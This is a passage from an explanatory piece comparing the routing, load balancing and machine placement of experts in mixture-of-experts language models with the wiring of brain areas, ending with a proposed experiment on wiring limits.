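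Extra experts can also be useful simply as storage. Wong and colleagues trained models to memorise a made-up phone book, which has no topics for experts to specialise in. Their design with more experts memorised more entries with the same amount of computation. After training on ordinary text, it also did better on factual questions but about the same on reasoning.

Spreading tokens evenly across experts limits how narrowly each can specialise. If each token uses 8 of 384 experts and the load is even, every expert processes about 2% of the tokens. If chemistry made up 1% of the text, an expert that received all of it would still draw about half its tokens from other subjects. Li points out that an even load does not show that experts have specialised usefully. Zoubeirou a Mayaki's (2026) worst-case analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, attributes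 any stronger benefit in practice partly to specialisation, but does not measure it.

Routing also differs from anatomy in that it changes with every token and every layer. A router can choose 8 experts out of 384 in about 10¹⁶ ways. Two brain areas can influence each other more or less strongly from moment to moment, but the axons between them stay in place. A brain saves wire by lacking most of the possible connections, whereas a mixture-of-experts system saves arithmetic by leaving most of its weights idle and still needs a network that can carry a token to any expert the router may choose.

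Assigning experts to machines is also a component placement problem, like arranging brain areas in the skull, but a poor layout is far easier to correct. Engineers can move a busy expert to another machine, or copy it there, without changing what the model computes.

Researchers could directly test whether a wiring constraint organises function in large models by training the same model with and without a limit on how many machines each token can be routed to. They could then check whether experts on the same machine come to process related tokens. If this happens only with the limit, it would be a large-scale version of the clusters that distance penalties produce in small networks.
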